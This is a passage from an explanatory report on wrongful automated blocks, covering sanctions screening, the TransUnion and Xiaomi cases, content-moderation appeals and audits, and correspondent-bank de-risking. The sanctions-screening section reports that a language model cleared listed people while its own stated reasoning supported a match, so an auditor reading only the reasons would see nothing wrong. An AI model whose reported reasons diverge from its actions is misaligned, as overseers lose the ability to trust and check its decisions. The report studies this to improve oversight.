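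The gain in detection did not reappear. The rule-based matcher missed 0.5 percent of true matches and GPT-4o missed 0.9 percent, while Claude Opus 4.5 missed about 8 percent. This is partly because OpenSanctions sets its matcher to catch nearly everything and leaves analysts to sort out the results. The language models had trouble with names written in different alphabets and sometimes treated a date that was off by one as proof that two records described different people.

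Huyut found similar weaknesses when three language models acted as the level-1 analyst under a written policy that allowed them to clear an alert only on clear evidence. The date rule had left 298 innocent customers for level 2, and the models left 206, 86 and 7. The models did better because they could distinguish similar surnames, which the date rule could not. However, they also cleared about 2 percent of the listed people.

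Huyut had decided in advance that a model would pass the safety test if its miss rate was no more than two percentage points worse than the rule's, allowing for chance. All three models passed, but Huyut then noticed that the rule appeared to have missed some listed people, which should have been impossible. A programming error had given 21 of them dates that conflicted with the list, so the rule correctly cleared them. Without those 21, the rule missed nobody, the models missed between 1.6 and 2.2 percent, and none passed.

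One model had 24 misses in the corrected data. In 17 of them, it cleared the alert even though its own assessment listed the name as a variant and the date as compatible. An auditor who read only the reasons would have found nothing wrong. Huyut recommends using ordinary software to compare dates, letting the model judge only names, and having people check a sample of the alerts that the model clears. This combination gives each part of the system the task it did best, but nobody has tested it.

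OpenSanctions now uses two models to merge duplicate records in its database. According to OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening*, one model proposes a decision, the other checks it for reasons to doubt it, and a human decides if they disagree. In one case, two records each described a substitute member of a municipal council in Austria, and conventional software scored the match at 0.97. A model detected that the councils were in different villages, Schlins and Schruns, because the records described the job. A payment message with only a name and an account number would provide much less information.

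### How many alerts are false

People in the industry often say that 90 to 95 percent of sanctions alerts are false. The claim is plausible but poorly sourced. An article on JD Supra, a site that publishes legal and business commentary, gives the rate as "up to 90%" and attributes it to ACAMS, an association of anti-money-laundering specialists. The article doesn't name a study, so readers cannot check which banks ACAMS looked at, when, or what it counted as false. "Up to 90%" is a maximum, so it cannot support a usual rate of 90 to 95 percent.

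A figure of this size is unsurprising when violations are rare, as the earlier example of 10,000 suppliers showed. No single figure can hold for every institution, because the share of false alerts depends on how many customers are listed. In Huyut's test, only about 60 percent of the customers with alerts were innocent, because one customer in ten was a listed person. A bank with hardly any listed customers could use the same software and find practically all its alerts to be false.

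The figure doesn't measure harm either. If an analyst clears an alert in a few minutes, the customer is delayed and may never notice. The alert shuts the customer out only if nobody clears it, or if a person or a program treats it as a decision. Cortez waited for hours at the dealership, but the staff apologised and she drove her car home the same day. Sergio Ramirez, who had a very similar alert from the same credit agency, could not buy his car.

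### Ramirez v. TransUnion

*Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, describes a false match at a Nissan dealership in California. In February 2011, Ramirez, his wife and his father-in-law had chosen a car and agreed the terms when the salesman ran a credit check and told Ramirez that he was on "a terrorist list". The credit agency TransUnion had put an alert on the first page of the report, with the names and birth dates of two sanctioned men. One was born in 1951 and the other in the 1960s, but the same report gave Ramirez's year of birth as 1976.

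Anyone who compared those dates could have cleared the alert at the desk, but the salesman refused to look into it further. He eventually agreed to sell the car to Ramirez's wife, who completed her own application and got the car about an hour later.

When Ramirez then tried to find out what had happened, the Treasury sent him to TransUnion, whose staff repeatedly told him that there was no alert on his report. TransUnion mailed him a copy without the alert. A day later, he learned from a separate letter, with no instructions for disputing it, that his name was a potential match. Ramirez cancelled a family holiday abroad because he feared what the match might lead to. He consulted a lawyer, wrote to TransUnion in March, and got the alert removed.

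TransUnion had been selling these alerts to lenders since 2002. Its supplier's software compared only first and last names, although TransUnion matched other records, such as tax liens, using at least one more identifier, such as an address or date of birth. Cortez sued in 2005 and won, and in 2010 another appeals court pointed out that TransUnion could have compared birth dates. That year the Treasury also warned TransUnion that a product without basic checks could harm innocent consumers.

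TransUnion responded by requiring an exact match of first and last names, which reduced its false-positive rate from about 5 percent to about 0.5 percent, but it still could not show that any alert it had sold was correct. The stricter rule produced far fewer alerts, but the remaining ones were no more believable because very few sanctioned people apply for car loans in the United States. Checking dates of birth, which TransUnion already had, would have helped much more.

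Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had asked for their credit reports between January and July 2011 and received the same kind of letter. A jury awarded them about $60 million, which the Ninth Circuit reduced to about $40 million. On 25 June 2021 the US Supreme Court overturned most of that award by five votes to four. It held that only people who had suffered concrete harm could seek damages in federal court, according to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 group members to potential lenders during those months. Crowell & Moring's *US Supreme Court Reverses Class Action Award Against TransUnion* explains that the other 6,332 had no right to sue. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that Congress had given consumers that right, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some* (2021). In August the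 Ninth Circuit's *Sergio Ramirez v. Trans Union LLC* (2021) returned the case to the trial court.

The majority's distinction makes some sense, because an alert that no lender has seen cannot have caused a lender to refuse anyone a loan. But the distinction also weakens the agency's reason to check its matches. At the same amount per person, damages for the 1,853 consumers would come to about $9 million instead of $40 million. Whether a false alert reaches a lender depends mostly on when the consumer next applies for credit, and the matching is just as careless if it never does.

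TransUnion's alert did not block anything by itself, and the company told Ramirez in a letter that lenders are supposed to verify a potential match. A purchasing agent that treats "potential match" as "do not pay" would make the same mistake as the salesman.

### Xiaomi v. Department of Defense

A perfect matching system would have prevented Ramirez's trouble, but it would not have helped Xiaomi, the Chinese smartphone maker, because Xiaomi really was the listed company. On 14 January 2021 the US Department of Defense put it on a list of "Communist Chinese military companies". Under a presidential order, Americans would be barred from buying Xiaomi shares from 15 March and would have to sell any they held within a year of the listing.

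The department gave no explanation at the time. When Xiaomi sued, the government produced a two-page memo, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia examined in detail in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021). The memo misquoted the law and relied on two facts. Xiaomi was investing in 5G and artificial intelligence, which also have military uses, and its chief executive had received a state award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics".

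The judge, Rudolph Contreras, was not persuaded by Xiaomi's work on 5G and AI or by the award. Xiaomi's competitors were also selling phones with 5G and AI features, and a company that ignored these technologies could not have competed for long. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award since 2004, including the maker of a well-known chili sauce and the head of an infant formula company. The law covered companies owned by, controlled by or affiliated with the Chinese military or a ministry. The government argued that "affiliated" could mean having a common purpose, but Contreras read it as requiring effective control or common ownership, and found neither. The government's lawyer conceded that it could not identify any transfer of technology from Xiaomi to the Chinese state.

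By then other organisations had acted on the listing. Xiaomi's share price had fallen 9.5 percent by mid-February, a loss of about $10 billion in market value, while the shares of similar companies rose. Morgan Stanley, JP Morgan and Goldman Sachs announced they would stop trading certain securities linked to Xiaomi, and the index publisher FTSE Russell decided to drop the company. A European customer withdrew from a planned partnership, and two other large customers said they would have to focus on other brands. Two senior recruits turned down jobs. Much of this evidence came from Xiaomi's co-founder, who had an obvious interest in the outcome, but Contreras found it concrete enough to establish serious harm.

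The banks and the index publisher were preparing for a restriction that would soon apply. Out of caution, the customers went further than the order required, since it restricted American investment but did not stop a European company from selling Xiaomi's phones. This over-compliance made the government's error more expensive for Xiaomi than the order alone would have.

On 12 March, three days before the ban was due to begin, Contreras suspended it in a preliminary ruling, finding that Xiaomi would probably win its case. Two days later the Treasury told investors they could keep trading the shares for the time being, as Steptoe's *OFAC FAQs Confirm the Suspension of the Restrictions on Xiaomi's Securities* reports. In May the Defense Department agreed to take Xiaomi off the list, according to JD Supra's *U.S. Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi*.

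The correction for Xiaomi had to come from outside the banks, as it did for Alessandro Bazzoni, the restaurant owner in Verona. More accurate screening would only have blocked more of the company's subsidiaries.

### Suppliers on risk-screening platforms

Many companies check their suppliers with third-party risk tools, which search sanctions lists, other watchlists and news reports. The JD Supra article that cites ACAMS is about these tools. It says there are no statistics on how often their alerts are false, and it uses the figure from bank screening instead. It also advises companies to monitor suppliers daily and to include the suppliers' associates. Each additional name can produce another false match, especially when the associates are people with common names.

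To illustrate the cost, the article reports that card companies' fraud filters wrongly blocked $118 billion of sales in 2014, while card fraud totaled $9 billion. The comparison makes the filters look worse than they were, because many of those shoppers will have paid another way and there would have been more fraud without the filters. A refused supplier, though, may find it harder to replace its customer than a shopper does to find another card.

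The article doesn't identify any supplier that one of these tools wrongly excluded, and none of the matching tests above tracked what happened to a company after an alert. Such exclusions could be common or rare, but it is fairly clear how they would happen. In the article's example, ten suppliers with a dozen alerts each leave a compliance team with 120 alerts to review. If the team is small and the buyer needs the parts this week, the buyer may order from a supplier with no alerts. The company's records would then show an open review, not a refusal.

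Ramirez learned of his false match because a salesman told him, and Xiaomi could read its name on a public list. But a supplier that loses an order because of a false match sees only that the customer chose another supplier, as customers often do for ordinary reasons.

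## Wrongful removals in content moderation and what appeals reveal

When software removes a user's post from a social media platform, the user usually gets a notice and can appeal, whereas a supplier that loses an order over a false match gets neither. Platforms must also publish some information about what happens after a removal. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains that the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to release data on their moderation at least once a year, and the largest services to do so twice a year.

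In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU, 19.3 million of them automatically, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Users appealed about 2.25 million removals, and Meta restored 786,034 items. It also closed 108.7 million accounts, 97 percent of them automatically.

These records also have faults. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports but listed no fully automated actions in the EU's public database of moderation decisions. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* shows that the company lowered its count of reinstated videos for one quarter of 2023 from 31,183 to 26,483 after finding bugs in its reporting system.

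### YouTube in spring 2020

YouTube's software normally flags suspicious videos and people decide what to do with them. Every quarter, these reviewers find that millions of flagged videos break no rules, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). When the pandemic sent reviewers home, YouTube let the software remove more videos by itself rather than flag only as many as the remaining staff could check. The company knew this would also remove some videos that broke no rules. For violent extremism and child safety, it deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

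April to June was the first full quarter under this arrangement. Comparing it with January to March is about the closest thing in the public record to an experiment in removing human review.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 or 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 160,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
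| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Press reports differ on how many videos YouTube removed in the first quarter. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives 6.1 million, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million. The lower figure fits better with YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled. The exact numbers of appeals are from MyJoyOnline, and the numbers of reinstated videos are from a copy of The Verge's August 2020 report.

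Uploaders appealed just under 3 percent of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. The software alone was evidently making more mistakes than the software and reviewers had made together. The size of the increase is harder to estimate because there is no reason to think the appealed videos were typical of everything YouTube removed. If they were, about three-quarters of the additional removals would have been wrong. Other factors could also have affected the comparison. The pandemic probably changed what people uploaded, YouTube assigned more staff to appeals, and some of the reinstatements may have come from appeals made in an earlier quarter.

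YouTube also reduced the damage from each mistake. It normally gives a channel a "strike" for breaking the rules and can close the channel after repeated strikes. If no human had reviewed a video, YouTube withheld the strike unless it was very confident of the violation. An operator whose guard has lost its human reviewers could similarly hold a doubtful payment without suspending the supplier's account.

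By September YouTube was planning to give human reviewers more of the work again, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020), which cites the Financial Times. Neal Mohan, the company's chief product officer, still defended the software's removals. Of the videos it removed that quarter, 44 percent had no views and more than 70 percent had fewer than ten. Removing a video that early is a clear gain if it is harmful, but an innocent video never gets an audience, which leaves its uploader in much the same position as someone whose action a guard stops before it takes effect.

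### Discord's bans and Meta's automated appeals

YouTube expected more mistakes and prepared for them, but Discord, a chat service with more than 200 million monthly users, issued about 8,200 mistaken bans without noticing. Its software compares uploaded images with known harmful material, and a match is supposed to pause the user's uploads until an employee reviews the image. From May 2026, a bug caused matches to trigger bans instead. Employees reviewed the images and cleared the accounts, but the bug kept the bans in place.

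In early July the software banned another 200 or so accounts over one weekend, this time for pictures with grids in them, such as chessboards and the inventory screens of the game Minecraft. Users' complaints led Discord to investigate. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) dates the company's public admission to 7 July. Discord apologised, said it "should have caught this sooner" and promised better safeguards, according to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026). It also said it had unbanned everyone, but Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) reports that other users disputed this in a note they added to the company's statement.

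Anyone who audited the employees' decisions during those two months would have found nothing wrong, because the decisions were correct but had no effect. To catch the fault, Discord would have had to check each account's status against the decision, for example with a daily list of accounts that reviewers had cleared but that were still banned. The ventilator maker needs a similar list for payments, because its compliance office could clear the valve supplier in an afternoon and the payment could still stay frozen if the decision never reached the payment system.

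Some Meta users say no person looked at their cases. In March 2026 the company announced that it would give AI more power to judge which accounts break its rules and to handle appeals, and months later it laid off thousands of employees, including people who did that work. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the results. Camille Hanson and her husband, who live in Portugal, taught English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion over "fraud and deception". Hanson appealed, and a week later an automated process rejected the appeal and notified her that she could not request another review.

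Meta replied that its new moderation tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 percent more violations. It added that older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. If the comparison is sound, replacing people with the new tools is a real improvement because it reduces both kinds of error. But for every 100 mistakes human staff would have made, the new tools would still make 87, and Meta did not say in its reply what those 87 people can do next.

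An automated appeal could help wrongly removed users if it looked at evidence that the first decision missed. Athenia Rodney, who has run a group called JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized control of them. If the hackers posted the material, a second model that examined the same images would reach the same result as the first, and both would be right about the images. Only other evidence, such as login records, could show that Rodney had not posted them. She sent Meta her identity documents and wrote to its employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the Times intervened.

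Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts in September. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post based on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News, recounts that Meta closed her appeal within minutes and never told her which rule she was accused of breaking. She paid $14.99 for a subscription that she thought would let her talk to a human, but it gave her another chatbot. Meta did not answer The Canadian Press's questions directly and referred the agency to a blog post about its support services. Nobody outside Meta knows whether the ban was a mistake. Ault suspects that someone tried to hack her account, but it is hard for her to contest the ban without knowing the reason for it.

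### Reversals at the platforms and outside them

Platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed in the DSA's first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1 percent of 45.3 million complaints, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which adds up the platforms' reports. The rate was 9.6 percent at YouTube, 46.2 percent at TikTok and 93.5 percent at the clothing retailer SHEIN. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and did not report the outcomes.

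A user who loses an appeal to the platform can go to an independent dispute body. Few do, and these bodies decided only 7,770 cases in the same half-year, but they ruled against the platform in 85.5 percent of them. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* gives two possible reasons: only the strongest cases may get this far, or platforms may review their own decisions too leniently.

A high success rate on appeal can partly reflect platforms' failure to submit the disputed material. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions the centre made from April 2025 to March 2026. In 72 percent of them, it found for the user by default because the platform had not sent the material. Users won 88 percent of all decisions, but only 59 percent of those in which the centre saw the material.

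Even that 59 percent is too high as a measure of wrongful removals, because it includes complaints that a platform had left harmful content up. The centre disagreed with the platforms on 63 percent of those complaints, compared with 52 percent of nearly 600 removal cases and 35 percent of fewer than 150 cases about suspended accounts. More than 5,000 people had brought eligible disputes about suspended accounts, so the centre had nothing to review for nearly all of them. A user who wins by default may still not get the account back, because the centre's decisions do not bind the platforms.

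### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The reversal rate can be far from the true error rate, as a small example shows, although *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* understandably calls it the closest thing to a "self-graded error rate" that the DSA provides.

Suppose a guard makes 100,000 blocks. The blocked parties appeal 5,000 of them, and the operator decides every appeal correctly, reversing 2,000. At least 2,000 blocks were therefore wrong. Nobody appealed the other 95,000, and any number of those may also have been wrong, so the total number of wrongful blocks could be anywhere from 2,000 to 97,000.

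An operator could report a 40 percent error rate by dividing the 2,000 reversals by the 5,000 appeals, which assumes that people who appeal are a random sample of everyone blocked. Dividing the reversals by all 100,000 blocks instead gives 2 percent, which assumes that every unappealed block was correct. If 5 percent of the unappealed blocks were mistakes, the total would be 6,750 wrongful blocks, or just under 7 percent.

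People who know they did nothing wrong may be more likely to appeal, in which case the reversal rate overstates the error rate. But people who never saw the notice, had little at stake or expected to reach another chatbot won't appeal even when they are right. Others appeal without a case. In the second half of 2025, YouTube suspended about 1.5 million users for "manifestly unfounded complaints". If many of its appeals are unfounded, its low reversal rate is weak evidence about the accuracy of its removals.

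Facebook's EU figures for the first half of 2025 show how much appeals vary with the reason for removal. The percentages are approximate because some complaints and restorations concern removals from earlier periods.

| Reason for removal | Items removed | Share appealed | Share of appeals that led to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1.6 million | 3% | 94% |
| Spam | 10.9 million | 4% | 27% |
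| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 14% | 55% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 21% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 23% | 17% |

Users rarely appealed cybersecurity removals, but nearly always won when they did. This could mean either that the software was often wrong and most people didn't appeal, or that one fault affected a small group who all appealed, while the other removals were correct. By the same arithmetic as in the example, somewhere between 3 and 94 percent of all Facebook's removals were wrongful.

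A reversal does not prove that the original decision was a mistake, either. A seller on SHEIN might have a listing restored after sending in a missing safety certificate, but the block was right on the evidence available at the time. And if the appeal is automated and tends to repeat the first decision, some of the 3,000 blocks it upheld were also wrong, so even the upper limit of 97,000 is too low.

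### Auditing a random sample

To avoid relying on complaints, the operator can draw a random sample of 1,000 of the 100,000 blocks, whether or not anyone appealed them. Two reviewers judge each case with all the relevant evidence and without knowing each other's decision, and a third settles disagreements. If they find 80 wrongful blocks, the best estimate of the wrongful share is 8 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. The total number of wrongful blocks is therefore probably between 6,300 and 9,700. A sample of only 200 with the same share of mistakes would still narrow the total to between about 4,000 and 12,000.

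This works because the cases are selected at random, so removals that nobody appealed enter the sample in proportion to their number. Random selection also lets a large operator reach the same margin of error as a small one with hardly more reviews.

Meta now does something close to this. Its staff re-examine samples of removed content, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to break ties, according to *Precision* (2025). Precision is the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first results, which were above 90 percent on Facebook and above 87 percent on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was wrong. By the end of June 2026, precision had reached about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, according to the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

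Meta also points out that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted. Because most posts are permitted, this much more flattering figure is close to the false-block rate, which is the share of permitted posts that are removed. The one-in-ten figure is the share of removals that are wrong.

If the audit's finding that one in ten removals was wrong also held for Facebook's EU removals in the first half of 2025, about 2.4 million of those were wrong, three times as many as Meta restored after complaints. The comparison is rough, because the audit was global and came slightly later, but it suggests that appeals corrected only a minority of the mistakes.

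Some accuracy figures do not come from random samples. Meta's indicator in the same EU report is the share of content it restored after its automated systems had acted on it, which was 4.1 percent across Facebook and Instagram. For Facebook posts and similar content, the share ranged from 5.9 percent in Slovenian to 24.7 percent in Maltese. The software may be worse at Maltese, or Maltese speakers may appeal more often. Meta cautions that not all restorations indicate errors and not all errors lead to restoration. Later checks confirmed the decisions of TikTok's systems 97.6 percent of the time, Global Dating Insights reports. The value of that figure depends on which decisions TikTok checked. The imaginary guard above would score 98 percent if its operator counted every block it had not reversed as correct.

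According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), the EU's reporting template requires the accuracy, precision and recall of automated removals, along with the method behind them. Recall is the share of all violations that the system catches, so to measure it, an operator has to sample both allowed and blocked content.

Audits also have weaknesses. When most removals are correct, even a low rate of reviewer error inflates the estimated share of wrongful ones. If 5 percent of removals were wrong and reviewers misjudged 5 percent of cases in either direction, they would report that 9.5 percent were wrong. Another weakness is that a company auditing itself measures whether it followed its own policy, which may prohibit more than the law does.

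An overall error rate can hide a high error rate in one category. Facebook removes hundreds of millions of items a quarter for spam and fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement, so a single sample would consist almost entirely of spam. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company measures precision separately for narrower groups, multiplies each group's error rate by its number of removals and adds up the results. Sampling can also miss short-lived faults. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug in late 2025 that briefly more than doubled wrongful removals, which a sample from another day would have missed.

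### From posts to payments

An operator of a guard can use the same method on its agents' blocked actions, but the guard must also save the information it had when it blocked each one, including the version of the list, the user's instructions and the state of the account. A deleted post can look the same months later, but whether an agent's payment was permitted may depend on facts that have since changed, so auditors need a record of those facts. For example, the purchasing budget may have had room for an order at ten in the morning and none at noon.

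Appeals are even less informative for agents than for platforms. The valve supplier never received a notice, so it will not appeal, and every block could be wrong even if the record shows no appeals or reversals. But the ventilator maker has an advantage over Facebook because it makes few blocks. In the earlier example, its screen flagged 110 of 10,000 suppliers, so it could examine all 110 instead of estimating how many were wrong.

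The biggest difference is how much a correction can repair. A platform can restore a wrongly deleted photograph with one command, and for an old family picture, that undoes most of the harm. Restoration does much less for the Hansons, who lost their shopfront, or for a political campaign. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reports that Meta blamed errors in its systems for last autumn's restrictions on the campaign of Brazil's president Lula and on the page of a US Senate candidate in Florida. Restoring a page after the vote does not make up for the campaigning time lost before it. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average to reach a decision. After a delay that long, paying the valve supplier would settle the invoice but not undo the hospitals' wait for ventilators.

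An audit of last month's blocks can therefore improve next month's, but it can't help a delivery that has already failed. For actions like these, the operator needs two separate queues. One is a random sample, which measures how often the guard is wrong. The other sends blocks that are still in force to someone who can lift them, starting with those where another day's delay would do the most damage. The operator should count these urgent cases in its error estimate only if they also turn up in the random sample, because it chose them for the harm a delay would cause, and they are no more typical of all blocks than appeals are.

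## How one exclusion spreads to other firms

A supplier left unpaid by a wrongful block may be unable to pay its workers and lenders or supply its other customers, so the block can harm firms that the guard never checked. Economists have traced this kind of damage from large banks' decisions to cut off smaller ones and from natural disasters that stopped factories, but nobody has traced it from an automated refusal.

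### Correspondent banks and the BNP Paribas fine

When a Croatian furniture maker sells to a shop in Chicago, the two firms' banks usually have no account with each other. A larger bank, called a correspondent, connects them. It holds a deposit from the Croatian bank and sends and receives foreign payments on its behalf. Correspondents also provide letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the seller once the seller shows it has shipped the goods. This lets firms trade when neither trusts the other enough to pay or ship first.

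The five largest US banks hold 92 percent of all US trade finance claims (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023). *Broken Relationships*, the paper that reports this figure, examines what happened to exporters in emerging Europe when correspondent banks withdrew.

Many of the withdrawals followed a single penalty. From 2004 through 2012, the French bank BNP Paribas moved billions of dollars through the US financial system for sanctioned Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban entities. In June 2014 it agreed to plead guilty, and it forfeited more than $8.8 billion and paid a $140 million fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Violate U.S. Economic Sanctions*. The total of about $8.9 billion surprised the industry. BNP Paribas had set aside only $1.1 billion for legal costs, and the previous record was the $1.9 billion that HSBC paid in 2012. The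 department also made clear that it could bring a case in a US court over any transaction in the world that threatened the integrity of the US financial system.

BNP Paribas had committed real violations for years, so a careful bank had less to fear. But a correspondent handles payments for another bank's customers, whom it has never met, and may earn little from them. As an invented example, suppose it makes $50,000 a year from serving a small bank and estimates a one-in-100,000 chance each year that the relationship will lead to a record fine. If the record is $1.9 billion, the expected cost is $19,000 a year and the relationship is worth keeping. If the record is $8.9 billion, the expected cost is $89,000 and the correspondent leaves, although the small bank has done nothing different. The operator's incentive to over-block, described earlier, can therefore end a whole relationship as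 well as stop a single payment.

Checking the small bank's customers more closely would reduce the risk, but that also costs money. Borchert and colleagues surveyed 91 local banks in 28 economies, from Central and Eastern Europe to North Africa, about why correspondents had pulled back. About 37 percent of the banks said the business was too small to justify the extra checks, and 32 percent blamed stricter enforcement of the rules on money laundering and terrorist financing. Only 3 percent pointed to lower demand from their own customers. Banks that have lost a service have some reason to blame regulators instead of their own weak controls. Their answers about customer demand are more reliable, and they make it unlikely that correspondents left because exporters no longer needed them.

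Some of these decisions may have been sensible, since a local bank with poor controls exposes its correspondent to crime. But a correspondent that drops a local bank also cuts off every exporter who uses it, including those nobody suspects of wrongdoing. For exporters, this practice, called de-risking, closely resembles a hard block, because they have no part in the decision and cannot overturn it by proving that their own trade is lawful.

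### Exporters who could not switch banks

To measure the damage, Borchert and colleagues needed to know what would have happened to the exporters if their banks had kept their correspondents. They studied Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey between 2011 and 2020. Surveys of 23 banks showed which had lost a correspondent and when. The researchers mapped the banks' branches and sorted towns by whether they had a branch of a bank that had lost a correspondent.

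They then paired each exporter in an affected town with one from an unaffected town. Both firms were in the same country and industry, and had similar exports, assets and productivity before the loss. If the share of firms that export fell from 90 to 70 percent in the affected towns and from 90 to 85 percent in the others, the estimated effect would be 15 percentage points, because five points of the fall would have happened anyway. This method, called difference-in-differences, allows the two groups to start from different levels but assumes that they would have changed in the same way without the loss.

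The data reasonably support that assumption. In the researchers' main method, the two groups' export trends did not differ significantly before the losses. In a second method, the affected firms had been doing slightly better, so their later fall probably did not continue an earlier decline.

A later analysis, reported in Borchert and De Haas's column *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (IPP Media, 2024), compared firms by their main bank instead of their town. The table shows the effects estimated from each comparison.

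| Outcome | Exporters in affected towns (2023) | Firms whose main bank lost a correspondent (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of exporting, at first | 3.8 points lower | 5.2 points lower |
| Probability of exporting, after four years | 35.2 points lower | 19.8 points lower |
| Export revenue | 53% lower after two years | 57% lower after four years |
| Jobs | 3.3% lower within a year, 11.8% lower after four | Lower at some firms |

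Some firms made up for lost exports by selling more at home, but many did not, and total revenue fell. *Broken Relationships* (Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues), in the version forthcoming in the Review of Financial Studies, also reports that some firms closed.

Both comparisons show that the damage grew for years, but the four-year effect on the probability of exporting is much smaller in the newer analysis. One possible reason is that records of a firm's main bank exist mostly for larger companies, which may cope better. The newer figure is safer to quote for a firm whose own bank is cut off, but neither should serve as a forecast for a particular exporter.

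Moving to another bank usually did not help these exporters. The comparison of towns counted all exporters, including those whose own banks had not lost a correspondent, and found that total exports from affected towns fell sharply. The totals would hardly have changed if customers of the affected banks could easily have switched. On average, about 60 percent of branches in an affected town had lost a correspondent, so another local bank had often lost one too.

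Small and young firms suffered most and found it especially hard to switch, as did firms whose bank already had few correspondents. A bank that loses its only correspondent may have no way to pay anyone abroad, while a bank with ten can send its payments through the other nine. Local banks that kept their access paid on average 35 percent more for it in 2019 than in 2017.

Ukrainian firms had similar trouble after a financial reform closed 104 banks. Earle, Gehlbach and Shpak (2024) linked loan records for 2007 to 2019 to data on the country's firms, and found that 70 percent of borrowers got their loans from a single main bank. When that bank closed, fewer than 13 percent later got a loan from a new lender. Some of the others may not have wanted one. But affected firms that survived employed about 13 percent fewer people in the first year and about 26 percent fewer over five years, and affected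 firms were 14 percent less likely to survive through 2019. Losing a source of credit is different from having a payment frozen, but in both cases a replacement existed in principle and most firms did not get it.

### Competitors and national totals

The total harm would be much smaller if other firms picked up the exports that affected firms lost. Borchert and colleagues tested this by looking at exporters in the same industry but in unaffected towns. As more of the industry was hit, these exporters' export revenue rose slightly, but their probability of exporting fell slightly. The researchers suggest that some foreign buyers who used several suppliers in a country moved all their orders to a different country when some of those suppliers ran into difficulty.

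An affected firm's probability of exporting fell by 11.2 percentage points on average over the period if no other firm in its industry was affected. The fall was smaller when more of the industry was affected, perhaps because foreign buyers then had fewer unaffected competitors to switch to.

The losses also appear in trade figures for 17 countries in emerging Europe. Borchert and colleagues compared the year before the BNP Paribas fine with the year after it. In countries that lost many correspondents, annual export growth fell by 8 percentage points more than in countries that lost few, and import growth fell by 24 points more. The export difference is large, given that average export growth had been 15 percent. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between similar firms, because countries can differ in many ways at once and the count of lost correspondents covers 2011 to 2016, not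 just the months after the fine.

The World Bank report *The Decline in Access to Correspondent Banking Services in Emerging Markets* found that the decline had a limited effect on national economies but an often intense one on the banks that were cut off, according to the Charity & Security Network, a group that works on charities' access to banking. Most of a country's trade may continue through banks that kept their links while particular firms lose nearly everything, so an official who watches only the national total could miss the problem.

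### Why a cheap part can stop a factory

An exporter that loses its bank sells less abroad. The ventilator maker's case also involves a firm further along the chain that needs the blocked supplier's product. The spread of such a loss is hard to study because, when a supplier and its customer both do badly, the customer's trouble may have come first. For example, a carmaker that sells fewer cars orders fewer tyres, so the tyre maker's output falls.

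Natural disasters avoid this difficulty. A flood hits a supplier's factory regardless of how well its customers are doing, so if the customers' output then falls, the flood is the likely cause. Barrot and Sauvagnat took this approach in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, using the supply links that publicly listed companies report. They found that when a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' output fell substantially and the customers also lost market value. The losses were especially large when the supplier made a "specific" input, one the customer could not easily get elsewhere. The damage also spread to the customers' other suppliers, which the disaster had not hit.

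The price of a part is a poor guide to the harm caused when it doesn't arrive. Suppose a ventilator sells for $10,000 and contains a $50 valve. If the cardboard packaging doesn't arrive, the buyer finds another box, perhaps at twice the price, and loses a few dollars on each machine. If the valve doesn't arrive, the buyer loses the whole $10,000 sale, which is 200 times the price of the valve. If each ventilator also needs a $500 motor, the motor supplier loses $500 for every machine the buyer doesn't build, even though the guard has approved all the supplier's invoices.

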